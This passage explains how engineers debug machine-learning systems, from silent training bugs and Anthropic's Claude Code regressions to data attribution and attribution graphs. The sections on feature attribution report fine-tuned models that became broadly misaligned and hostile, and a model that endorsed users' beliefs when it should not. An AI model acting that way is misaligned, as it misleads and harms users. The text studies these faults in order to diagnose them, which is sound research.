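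Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A bug that affects 0.8% of requests can also lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the typical variation from chance on many benchmarks. If a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, for example, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points. An evaluation would also miss the routing bug if its requests didn't pass through the faulty routing. The company therefore planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Its privacy rules had also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about.

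### A setting, a bug and a sentence

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported another decline in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced it to three changes in the software around the models:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
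- On 26 March it introduced code to delete a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the code delete reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits. Engineers corrected this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a sentence to the standing instructions, limiting the model to 25 words between uses of its tools and usually 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of tests had shown no harm. A broader set of tests, run while engineers removed the instructions one line at a time, showed a 3% drop, and the company deleted the sentence on 20 April.

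Only the repeated deletion was clearly a bug. It had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. When engineers later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the surrounding code, it found the bug, though Opus 4.6 did not.

The other two changes did what their authors intended. Any wrong answers they caused were therefore learned errors under the working definition, even though the company could remove them by changing a setting or deleting a sentence.

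### How training hides bugs

During training, a model's weights adjust to faulty code and may compensate for much of the damage, whereas the other lines of an ordinary program stay the same when one line is wrong.

Suppose the one-weight model has correct examples, which pair 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3, but a bug in the training program doubles each input. The model then receives 2, 4 and 6 and has to produce 1, 2 and 3. Training settles on a weight of 0.5, and the average loss is zero. If the program that runs the finished model also doubles its inputs, every answer is right. If that program reads its inputs correctly, every answer is half what it should be, and an engineer who looks at the training loss will find nothing wrong.

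Engineers call such bugs silent because they raise no alarm. Often the only symptom is somewhat worse results. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Amazon uses to look for bugs before long training runs. They applied it to five recent models and three frameworks (collections of code for training models on many processors) and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

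In one case, the code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of 32 large tables of weights. The tables were square, so a check of their dimensions could not detect the swap. Training started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss fell, and the run passed the system's test for stable training. In another case, the training code for GLM-5.3-Flash ignored the token that ends a reply, so the model got no training in when to stop. Users could easily mistake the model's rambling for a learned habit.

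Rounding can also keep a model from learning while the training run continues. One framework stored weights in a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a typical training step changes a weight by about 0.000005, so the stored value usually rounds back to its old value. In their sample, 92% of the weights that should have changed in one step did not, although the loss looked normal.

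### Copies that drifted apart

A silent bug can also affect only how processors cooperate. In 2022, Hugging Face used 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for three and a half months to train BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights. The software divided the large layers among GPUs but gave each GPU a complete copy of some small layers, and these copies had to stay identical. To prevent overly large updates, the program limited the slopes it used to adjust the weights. A bug applied this limit to the small layers on only the first GPU, so the copies slowly diverged.

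*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody noticed the bug for ten days, because the loss and accuracy looked normal. Each GPU was training with its own copy, so the damage would appear only when someone merged the copies into one model. The researchers reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging the copies raised the loss on validation text, which the model had not trained on, by 1.14% after 2,000 steps and 3.05% after 4,000.

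A program could have detected the drift almost immediately by comparing the copies after each step. "These copies are equal" is an invariant, a rule that should hold throughout a run. Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, that finds such rules automatically. It records what happens inside training programs that are known to work, such as published tutorials, and proposes rules that fit the records. It also works out when each rule applies, because some weights should differ between GPUs, such as those of a layer divided among them. It then checks the rules during new training runs.

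TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. Existing methods caught only two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in widely used libraries. But its rules come from existing programs, so they may not cover the new code that a new kind of model requires. Wen and colleagues therefore compare such code with the version that the model's developers released.

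### Where the bugs are

TrainCheck's developers also studied 88 silent training errors whose causes were known. They attributed 32% to the user's program, 32% to frameworks, 12% to mathematical routines, 12% to hardware and 8% to compilers. One user's program did not clear the slopes from the previous step, so old slopes kept mixing with new ones. Another listed the weights to update and then changed the model, so training updated the wrong weights. Some of the 88 errors came from poor design choices, such as an unsuitable loss function, rather than from bugs.

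Some bugs in training software cause obvious failures. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 bugs that developers had fixed in three frameworks. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect results and failed installations. The symptom gave little help in finding the cause, because nearly every type of cause could produce any of these symptoms, or slow running. Most causes were familiar programming mistakes, such as misusing a library, choosing a wrong setting or forgetting to check a condition. About 48% of the repairs changed ten lines or fewer, while 20% changed more than 50. The study covers only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed, so it probably undercounts silent ones.

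### Repairing bugs that leave the score unchanged

AI models can now repair many bugs in machine-learning programs, but they do much worse when the program's own test score looks normal. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent insert bugs into working programs and kept only the altered programs that crashed or scored clearly worse. Other models then had to repair the programs without being told what was wrong. A repair counted as complete only if the score returned to at least 99% of its original value and an AI judge confirmed that every harmful bug was gone.

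For the hardest level, the researchers doubled the size of the programs and inserted between 23 and 60 bugs in each. Claude Opus 5.5 had these results on 22 programs at each level:

| Bugs per program | Programs completely repaired | Average share of original score recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 92.2% |
| 23 to 60 | 9.1% | 77.8% |

When each program had ten bugs, the model recovered most of the score but fully repaired only three of the 22 programs. A good score was therefore weak evidence that all the bugs were fixed.

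Wu and colleagues use "silent" more narrowly than usual, for bugs that leave the validation score unchanged and damage only the predictions on the final test. In one program, an off-by-one error in numbering the labels left the validation score at 0.953 but cut the test score to 0.017. This can happen if a program numbers its classes from 0 during training and validation but from 1 when it writes its final predictions to a file. The model still recognises the pictures or sounds, but nearly every label in the file is wrong.

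All the models fixed a substantially lower share of silent bugs than of visible ones. This makes sense because running the program doesn't show that a silent bug exists or that a repair has worked, so a model has to find the mistake by reading the code. The bugs were artificial, though a human expert judged 27 of 30 randomly sampled bugs to be plausible in real software.

### Diagnosing faults from the course of training

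Some diagnostic tools try to infer the type of fault from how the loss, accuracy and other measurements change during training. Their developers usually train a classifier on many faulty runs and test it on others. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, argues that such tests overstate how well the tools diagnose faults if runs of the same program appear in both the training and test sets.

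Jahan inserted faults into 38 small neural-network programs and recorded 5,542 training runs. A classifier had to choose between four types of fault, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Its accuracy was 46.9% when it had seen other runs of the same program, but only 27.9% on new programs. Using the same measurements, a classifier could also tell which of the 38 programs had produced a run, with 62% accuracy. The fault classifier could therefore do well on programs it had seen by recognising the program and choosing its most common fault, much as an image classifier can recognise wolves by the snow in the background.

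To check this explanation, Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, which made them useless for learning about faults. On a version of the task with six types of fault, accuracy fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. Some simpler warnings did carry over to new programs, where the classifiers were good at predicting which runs would become numerically unstable. Of those runs, 96% became unstable in the first pass through the data. The programs were much smaller than language models, and it is not clear that the same measurements would work at that scale.

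### Telling a bug from a learned error

When a model gives a wrong answer and nobody knows the cause, engineers can narrow it down with five tests:

| Test | Result that narrows the search | What the opposite result means |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same weights on a second implementation | Different answers suggest a bug in one of the programs | The same wrong answer suggests that the cause is in the weights |
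| Undo the last change to the code | If the wrong answer disappears, the change triggered it | The cause is older, or there are several causes |
| Check invariants | A broken rule usually means a bug in that part of the program | Only the bugs that would break these rules are unlikely |
| Train on a single small batch | If the model can't learn even these few examples, the training code or settings are probably wrong | Many silent bugs are still possible |
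| Train again with a different random seed | If the wrong answer disappears, it may have depended on chance | The cause is probably in the data, the objective or the code |

A second implementation is another program that should compute the same thing from the same weights. Engineers should compare the two programs' scores rather than their texts, because rounding can change a text even when there is no bug. They also have to decide how large a difference rounding can explain. Wen and colleagues compare the slopes from a single training step, estimate the normal variation, and report a fault when the difference exceeds four times that amount. In their data, the difference was at most 3.44 times the normal variation in sound runs and at least 4.35 times in runs that failed because of a known bug, so the margin is fairly narrow.

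Two programs can agree on a wrong answer because they share faulty code. A very new model may have no second program to compare against. An error that comes from the weights may also be the result of a bug in the training code. The model that wrote obscene text would have done so on any correct implementation, because the reversed signs had affected its training.

Engineers can quickly undo a change that affects only how a finished model runs. If the change was to training code, they also have to train the model again. The change that triggered a problem may itself be correct, as when Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug. If several bugs overlap, users may still have similar complaints after one is fixed.

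An invariant, a rule that a model's outputs should obey, can reveal a bug even when the correct output is unknown. In most image classifiers, for example, the result for one picture should not depend on the others in its batch. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a tool that replaces one picture and checks whether the results for the rest change. The tool found a bug in GCViT, an image model in a popular library. GCViT divides each picture into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole picture. For two pictures, A and B, with two windows each, the windows were in the order A, A, B, B, but the summaries were in the order A, B, A, B, so some windows received the wrong picture's summary. Changing one instruction fixed the bug. CLIP also fails this check, but by design, because it compares each picture with all the texts in its batch. Engineers therefore have to know which invariants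 a model should obey.

Training on one small batch is a commonly recommended test, because a working model should be able to memorise a few examples. But a model with a bug can often do this too, as the one-weight model did when its inputs were doubled. Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into two groups of models, one of 103 and one of 191. The single-batch test detected 24% of the bugs in the first group and 22% in the second, while all 18 checks in Gwardys's own tool together detected 78% in both. The single-batch test required the loss to fall by only 10% within 100 steps, so a stricter version might have caught more. Gwardys also chose which bugs to insert, and the results on real bugs were more modest. Of 28 PyTorch bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, only three were of a kind that any test before training could find.

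Changing the seed is not enough to tell bugs from learned errors. A bug that reverses the reward affects every run, but so does a misleading pattern in the data, such as the ink marks around skin lesions. An error that disappears with a new seed may come from underspecification, or from a bug that takes effect only with some starting weights or some orders of the examples. Small differences between runs may not come from the seed at all. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that identical training runs with the same seed could differ in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points.

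All five tests can mislead if a processor is defective. Some GPUs occasionally return wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the damage can look like a bug in the code or a problem with the data. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, ran the same deterministic training program on healthy and defective machines, so they could attribute any difference to the hardware. Standard hardware tests may miss these defects, because some appear only with particular training data. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, finds them by repeating the exact work during which a failure occurred, a method it used to deal with 40 such incidents.

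If independent programs give the same wrong answer, the invariants hold, the hardware is sound and the error recurs with every random seed, then the most likely explanation is that the model learned the error. This doesn't prove that the training code is free of bugs, but it gives engineers good reason to start looking at the training data.

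## Tracing a learned error to its cause

Because the gardener forgot to water one tray, the model learned a threshold of 19°, although seeds sprout from 11° upwards. This error can be correctly located in three places. In the training data, it is the wrong "no" for 18°. In the weights, it is the threshold, the model's only number. Among the inputs, it is the range from 11° to 19°, where every prediction is wrong.

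Anyone can find all three when there are only ten trays and one number. Language models have billions of weights, and developers train the largest on trillions of tokens, so researchers use different methods to find each of the three.

### Why weights do not read like source code

A reader of `average_positive` had the names `total` and `used`, a comment giving the purpose, and statements with fixed meanings, but a file of weights contains only tables of numbers. Nobody had a reason for making a weight 0.0137 rather than 0.0152, so no reason is recorded. Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that people can follow control and data flow through an ordinary program, while a single number in a network may mean little outside its table.

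The intermediate values that a network computes are also hard to interpret. Each neuron, the network's basic unit, combines its inputs into one number. Researchers can record that number for thousands of texts and look for what the texts with the highest values have in common. But most neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, according to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The usual explanation is superposition, the overlap of features that Gorton and Lewis blamed for adversarial examples.

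Suppose that two neurons have to represent three concepts:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Piano | -0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday | -0.5 | -0.87 |

A value of -0.5 in the first neuron could mean a piano or a Tuesday. The two neurons' values together identify the concept, as long as only one concept is present. If a text mentions a piano on a Tuesday, the values add up to -1 and 0, the exact opposite of the values for a dog. To interpret such a network, researchers have to find the combinations of neurons it uses without a list to work from.

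### Training again without one example

The most direct way to find out whether a training example caused an error is to remove it and train again. The leave-one-out influence of an example is the resulting change in the model's loss on a chosen question, called the query. The one-weight model had three examples, and the typo in the last one raised the model's weight from 1 to 1.64. If the query is the input 1, whose right answer is 1, the loss is 0.41. Removing that example and training again reduces the loss to 0.

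Nobody can repeat this for millions of examples. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for a training example *z* and a query *q* as

influence = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇*L*(*z*), the training gradient, is the slope of the loss on the training example with respect to each weight. Training stopped where the slopes of all the examples cancelled out. Without this example, the others push the weights in the direction of its slope.
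- *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of how quickly the slopes of the average loss change as the weights change. It converts the push into a movement. If the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place and they move only a little. If it is nearly flat, they move a long way.
- ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ, the test gradient, is the slope of the loss on the query. Multiplying by it converts the movement of the weights into a change in that loss.

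Dividing the product by the number of training examples gives the predicted effect of removing *z*. For the typo, the training gradient is -6.43, the Hessian is the single number 9.33, and the test gradient is 1.29. The influence is 1.29 × (1 / 9.33) × (-6.43) = -0.89, and a third of that is -0.30. The same calculation for all three examples gives:

| Example removed | Weight after retraining | Real change in the loss | Predicted change |
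|---|---|---|---|
| 1 paired with 1 | 1.69 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| 2 paired with 2 | 1.90 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| 3 paired with 6 | 1.00 | -0.41 | -0.30 |

The formula correctly identifies the typo as the only example whose removal would help. Its predictions are too small because it treats each removal as a tiny adjustment, but each example is a third of the data.

### Predictions compared with real retraining

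The Hessian of a model with a billion weights would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train a network for that long. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with the standard corrections for this, the formula estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect.

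Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid both problems by working backwards through the whole training run. They give every example an importance of 1 and calculate how the final loss on the query would respond to a slight change in that importance. To do this, they add up each training step's contribution to the response, starting from the last step. The result is an exact slope, called a metagradient.

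The standard way to judge such predictions is to retrain the model, but retraining it thousands of times, leaving out one example each time, takes too much computation, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains. Researchers therefore remove many examples at once by training a model on each of several random subsets of the data. They predict each model's loss, then calculate how well the predicted ranking of the losses matches the actual ranking. A perfect match scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

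When each subset left out a random 1% of the data, Ilyas and Engstrom's method scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It scored 0.97 on fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, where existing methods did no better than guessing. The scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a slope describes only small changes well.

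These predictions apply to a single training run, with the random seed and the order of the examples fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom chose this setting because differences due to chance have no cause in the data. If one retinal model misreads a photograph and another with a different seed reads it correctly, their shared training data can't explain the difference. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and developers may have to modify their training procedure to achieve this.

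Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A query took 15 minutes for the small classifier, but for a leading chatbot it would be far too expensive to justify explaining one wrong date. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many queries. *GUILD* (2026) already uses it in robotics-style imitation learning to estimate which recorded demonstrations help or harm performance, and so guide what to collect next.

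The approximate methods are worse at prediction but can answer many queries after a single pass through the data. They have been used on larger models than those on which their predictions have been checked by retraining. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compressed the stored gradients enough to use influence functions on a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, but they compared predictions with retrained models on GPT2-small, which has 124 million weights. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) also uses GPT-2 for this check, with 100 copies each retrained on half of the data.

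### Whether the highest-ranked examples contain the cause

A method could predict the effect of random removals well and still be poor at identifying which examples to read. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this directly. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that showed some property, such as a point of grammar. If only the first model learned the property, they knew it had done so because of the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential were among those removed.

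The results depended strongly on the property. Up to 86% of the top ten were relevant for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", where a simple keyword search got 100%. For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both the city and the country.

Many of the other sentences were still related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For factual queries, a typical influential sentence mentioned only one of the two names, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

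Facts were also surprisingly hard to remove. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts that its text supported. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, and many that mentioned only one, but the retrained model lost only 261 of those facts. It presumably predicted the others from related text. Deleting sentences even corrected some errors. In their example, a model trained without sentences about Warsaw chooses Prague instead of Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. The error came partly from true sentences about another country, which an editor checking the text for mistakes would not have marked.

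The researchers' largest collection had 5.6 billion tokens, about half a percent of a trillion. They used one random seed and ranked sentences by comparing a right answer with a wrong one, a method that requires knowing the right answer.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied why attribution fails. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same made-up word. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it, so they knew which documents attribution should find. When each fact had one document, a common method called TRAK found about 90% of these documents. With 50 documents for each fact, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC, another common method, fell from 70% to 45%.

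Part of the problem is that the methods average over all the tokens in a document, though only a few state the fact. Another part is that the usual gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives a token. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes only a hundredth of what it would without that factor. This makes a fact harder to trace to its source when the model has learned it well. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points.

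Repetition causes a more basic problem that better approximations can't solve. If 50 documents state the same false date, removing one and retraining will probably leave the model's answer unchanged. Each document's leave-one-out influence is therefore close to zero, even though together they caused the error. The 6,000 insecure programs that made GPT-4o hostile may be another example. Betley and colleagues identified the cause by changing the whole set and retraining, and no single program would have explained the hostility.

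The version of the contrast written for the general public held that nobody can work out which data caused a model's mistake. This is a fair description of a large language model's original training, but it is too pessimistic for fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, developers know the data, can repeat the training, and have predictions that closely match the results. The data for the original training is too large for anyone to repeat the training as a check, and in the small models where researchers have checked, most of the top-ranked sentences did not state the fact in question.

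### Attribution graphs

A different kind of search looks for the step inside the model where a particular answer went wrong. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in four steps:

1. They trained a replacement model that imitates the original but uses 30 million "features" in place of its neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, so each is more likely to represent a single concept.
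2. They labelled features by reading the texts on which each was most active.
3. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the answer. The attribution graph shows these effects, without the minor ones.
4. They tested the graph by strengthening or weakening groups of features in the original model.

Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Zeller ran the same kind of test on `sample` when he changed the list's size by hand and let the program continue.

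"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" begins its account of a hallucination with two questions that the model handled well. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. The attribution graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "basketball". In this case, features for familiar names and known answers had suppressed the "can't answer" group.

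The researchers then asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the same "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model probably recognised the name, which suppressed its usual refusal and led it to produce a plausible title.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Strengthening the "known answer" group in the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. Weakening it in the question about Karpathy eventually made the model decline to answer. But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. The researchers also had to push the features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

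The labels give researchers a partial standard for judging whether a value inside the network is wrong, which a list of neuron values does not. Just as the midpoint in a binary search should never be negative, a feature that means "the answer is known" should not be active when the model doesn't know the answer. This standard is only as good as the label, which is a person's interpretation of a feature in an imperfect copy of the model. The graph also doesn't show which training text made Karpathy's name familiar.

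Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples all come from that quarter. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes "error nodes" that represent the difference, and nobody can interpret these nodes. A trained person usually understands a good graph within one or two hours, and checking it takes longer. Anthropic has estimated that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words, and the long reasoning of current models runs to thousands of words.

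### Comparing good and bad answers

A graph explains one answer at a time. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI looked for features behind a type of bad behaviour. Their features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the values inside a model as a combination of a few items from a long list, which here had about two million items.

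They used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on false health information, much as GPT-4o did after training on insecure code. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one good and one bad in each pair, from prompts that sometimes led to either. They then estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer.

An exact estimate would require setting the feature to its average value and running the model again, two million times for every answer. They used an approximation that needs only the slope of the loss:

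contribution ≈ −(slope of the loss along the feature) × (the feature's value − its average value)

For example, if the loss on an answer falls by 0.2 for each unit of the feature, and the feature is 3 units above its average, the contribution is −(−0.2) × 3 = 0.6. Setting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6, making the answer less likely. The estimate can be poor if the slope changes a lot between the feature's value and its average.

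The researchers suspected the features that contributed much more to the bad answers than to the good ones. They strengthened or weakened each of the top 100 and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. For many of the features, this changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. An older method, which picked the features whose activity differed most between a misaligned model and a well-behaved one, found fewer such features.

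They repeated the experiment with a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs of answers. The top feature was the same in both experiments. It was most active on angry political writing. Strengthening it in well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. Nobody had expected these two faults to share a cause, and searching the training data for one would not obviously have led to the other.

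The cause can also be a feature that is too weak. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes helpful-assistant features, linked to good behaviour, that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Like the missing check in Heartbleed, this kind of loss is harder to notice than the presence of something wrong.

Critics doubt that sparse autoencoders are a sound basis for this work. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on Stanford's website, repeats the complaints that training them is more art than science and that they do worse than simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for such techniques. The OpenAI experiments partly address these doubts, because the researchers judged each feature by its effect on the model's answers. But strengthening a feature shows that it can produce bad behaviour, and this is weaker evidence that it did so in a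 particular answer.

Features may also improve the search for training data. *Concept Influence* (2026) searches for examples that strengthen a concept inside the model, using the concept's activity in place of the loss on a query. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the usual method tends to find examples that share general topics with the query, while the new one finds examples of the concept more directly.

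### Groups of inputs that fail together

A hospital that knows its model misreads photographs from one type of camera can stop using the model on those photographs without knowing the cause. An average score can hide which inputs are affected. Suppose a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 pictures correctly, and 200 of the pictures show animals in snow. If it gets 160 of those 200 wrong, its error rate is 80% on the snow pictures and about 3.5% on the rest, but its overall accuracy is still 95%.

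This is easy to calculate once somebody thinks of snow. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) used a second model, CLIP, to suggest such groups. CLIP learned from captioned pictures and can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. The study examined a classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes, including trucks, cats and ships, and fitted a formula that translates the classifier's internal representation of a picture into CLIP's.

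They could then test whether the classifier represents a picture of a truck as more "metallic" than "eared", and repeat this for every pair from a list of 18 concepts. They compared the trucks it labelled correctly with those it mislabelled, and found which concepts it had failed to recognise in the mislabelled ones.

The same translation also showed roughly where in the network a mistake arose. An image classifier has an encoder, which turns the picture into an internal representation, and a head, which turns the representation into a label. If CLIP's way of assigning labels produced the right label from the translated representation, the encoder had probably worked correctly and the head had caused the mistake. Otherwise, Hu and colleagues attributed the mistake to the encoder. They attributed about 40% of ordinary mistakes to the encoder and 60% to the head, but 90% of the mistakes on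 adversarial images to the encoder.

These shares depend on CLIP being right and on the translation being accurate. Hu and colleagues left retraining and repair for later work, so they did not confirm that a part was at fault by correcting it. But they could detect likely mistakes with about 80% accuracy by comparing a new picture with the patterns for earlier right and wrong answers.

For language models, researchers can look for the parts of a prompt that trigger an error. Delta debugging does this by deleting pieces of the input, but removing words from a question may change its meaning. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* describes a method that randomly varies the context many times and measures how often a hallucination occurs, to find the word sequences that tend to trigger it. The paper proposes that false answers occur when frequent but misleading associations outweigh the correct ones,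 and it reports supporting evidence from the training text.

Any search through many groups of inputs will find some on which the model looks bad by chance. If an engineer examines 300 groups on which the model does no worse than usual, and flags those with results so poor that chance would produce them only 5% of the time, about 15 groups will be flagged by mistake. The engineer can guard against this by testing the model on new inputs from a suspected group, which takes little compute because it requires no training.

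### How the searches compare with debugging

Each of these methods has a close relative among the techniques for finding bugs:

| Method | Software counterpart | Finds | Check | Cost | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data attribution | Searching through old versions | Training examples | Train again without them | Three to five training runs per query for Ilyas and Engstrom's method | Score of 0.97 in fine-tuning; at most 35% of top sentences relevant for facts in original training |
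| Attribution graphs | Stepping through a run | Features behind one answer | Change the features | Hours per short prompt | Insight on about a quarter of prompts |
| Comparing features in good and bad answers | Scoring lines by the tests that execute them | Features behind a type of answer | Change the features and grade new answers | Dozens of paired answers and a trained autoencoder | Many of the top 100 had the expected effect |
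| Finding failing groups | Delta debugging | Inputs with something in common | Test new inputs from the group | Running the model on a test set | About 80% accuracy in detecting mistakes |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Tools for ordinary bugs don't always succeed. Jahan, Shah and colleagues built one for faults in the programs that define and train networks. Of 52 real faulty programs, it recognised about 94% as faulty and identified the root cause in about 63%.

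The largest difference in effort is between searching old versions of a program and searching training data. Bisection needs few tests because each version either contains the faulty change or doesn't. Suppose a team instead splits a model's training data in half and trains a new model on each half. If both halves contain the false date, both models may repeat it. If the error needs examples from both halves, it may disappear from both models. Either way, the team has trained two models and still doesn't know which half to search.

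The searches inside a model are closer to ordinary debugging, because researchers can change a feature and rerun a prompt in seconds, as Zeller could change the size of the list. But Zeller's search ended at a line of code, and understanding the error in that line gave him the fix, `argc - 1`. The graph for the Karpathy question ends at a group of features that should have been less active. It doesn't show which weights to change, or how to change them without making the model forget facts about Michael Jordan.

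## Fixing a bug and fixing a model

`average_positive` gave the wrong average because it counted every reading instead of only the positive ones. Moving one line inside a pair of braces fixes that:

```
if (readings[i] > 0) {
    total = total + readings[i];
    used = used + 1;
}
```

Careful teams follow a routine even for an edit this small. The programmer first writes a regression test, which calls the function with the readings 4, -1 and 5 and reports an error unless the result is 4.5. The test fails on the old code, which shows that it detects the bug. The programmer then makes the change, called a patch, and runs the new test and all the older ones. A colleague reviews the patch, and the team releases a new version. The team keeps the test, so if anyone later undoes the change by accident, the team will probably find out before the users do.

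This patch also breaks the case where none of the readings is positive. The old function divided 0 by the number of readings and returned 0. The new one divides 0 by 0, which on ordinary processors gives a special value meaning "not a number", and that value spoils every later calculation that uses it. A test for this case would have caught the problem, but nobody had written one. The comment above the function doesn't define the average of no readings, so people could disagree about whether this is a bug.

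### How often patches are wrong

Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined fixes to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes they sampled for bugs in released versions were wrong and affected users. For concurrency bugs, the type that lost the bank deposit, 39% of fixes were wrong. Developers who had never worked on the files concerned wrote 27% of the wrong fixes.

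These figures are old, and operating systems are harder to repair than most programs. *RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026) gives newer figures for the Firefox browser. Of 97,347 changes merged between May 2019 and January 2025, 12.2% were later identified as the source of a bug. The changes include new features as well as fixes, and the percentage leaves out bugs that nobody has found or traced to a change. One patch restored a missing scrollbar on the settings page and would have passed a regression test for it, but it also made the search box move whenever a search found nothing.

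Other patches remove only part of a bug. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies 26 faulty security patches for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In 11 cases, the patch missed some of the affected code. In the other 15, it repaired the fault wrongly or added a new one. Some developers had dealt with the visible crash but not its cause. Others had corrected one file system and overlooked another with the same fault. In one patch from 2005, a programmer cleared the same field twice instead of clearing two different fields, and the missed field leaked leftover data for more than four years before anyone noticed. The researchers found these cases by searching for patches that people had described as incomplete or incorrect, so the total doesn't show how common such patches are.

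The correction to a bad patch can also be wrong. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes chains in which the fix for one regression causes the next. Such chains should usually be short. If one patch in five is wrong, and corrections fail equally often, two attempts fix 96% of bugs and three fix more than 99%. In practice later attempts probably fail more often, because a bug that one programmer failed to fix is likely to be harder than average.

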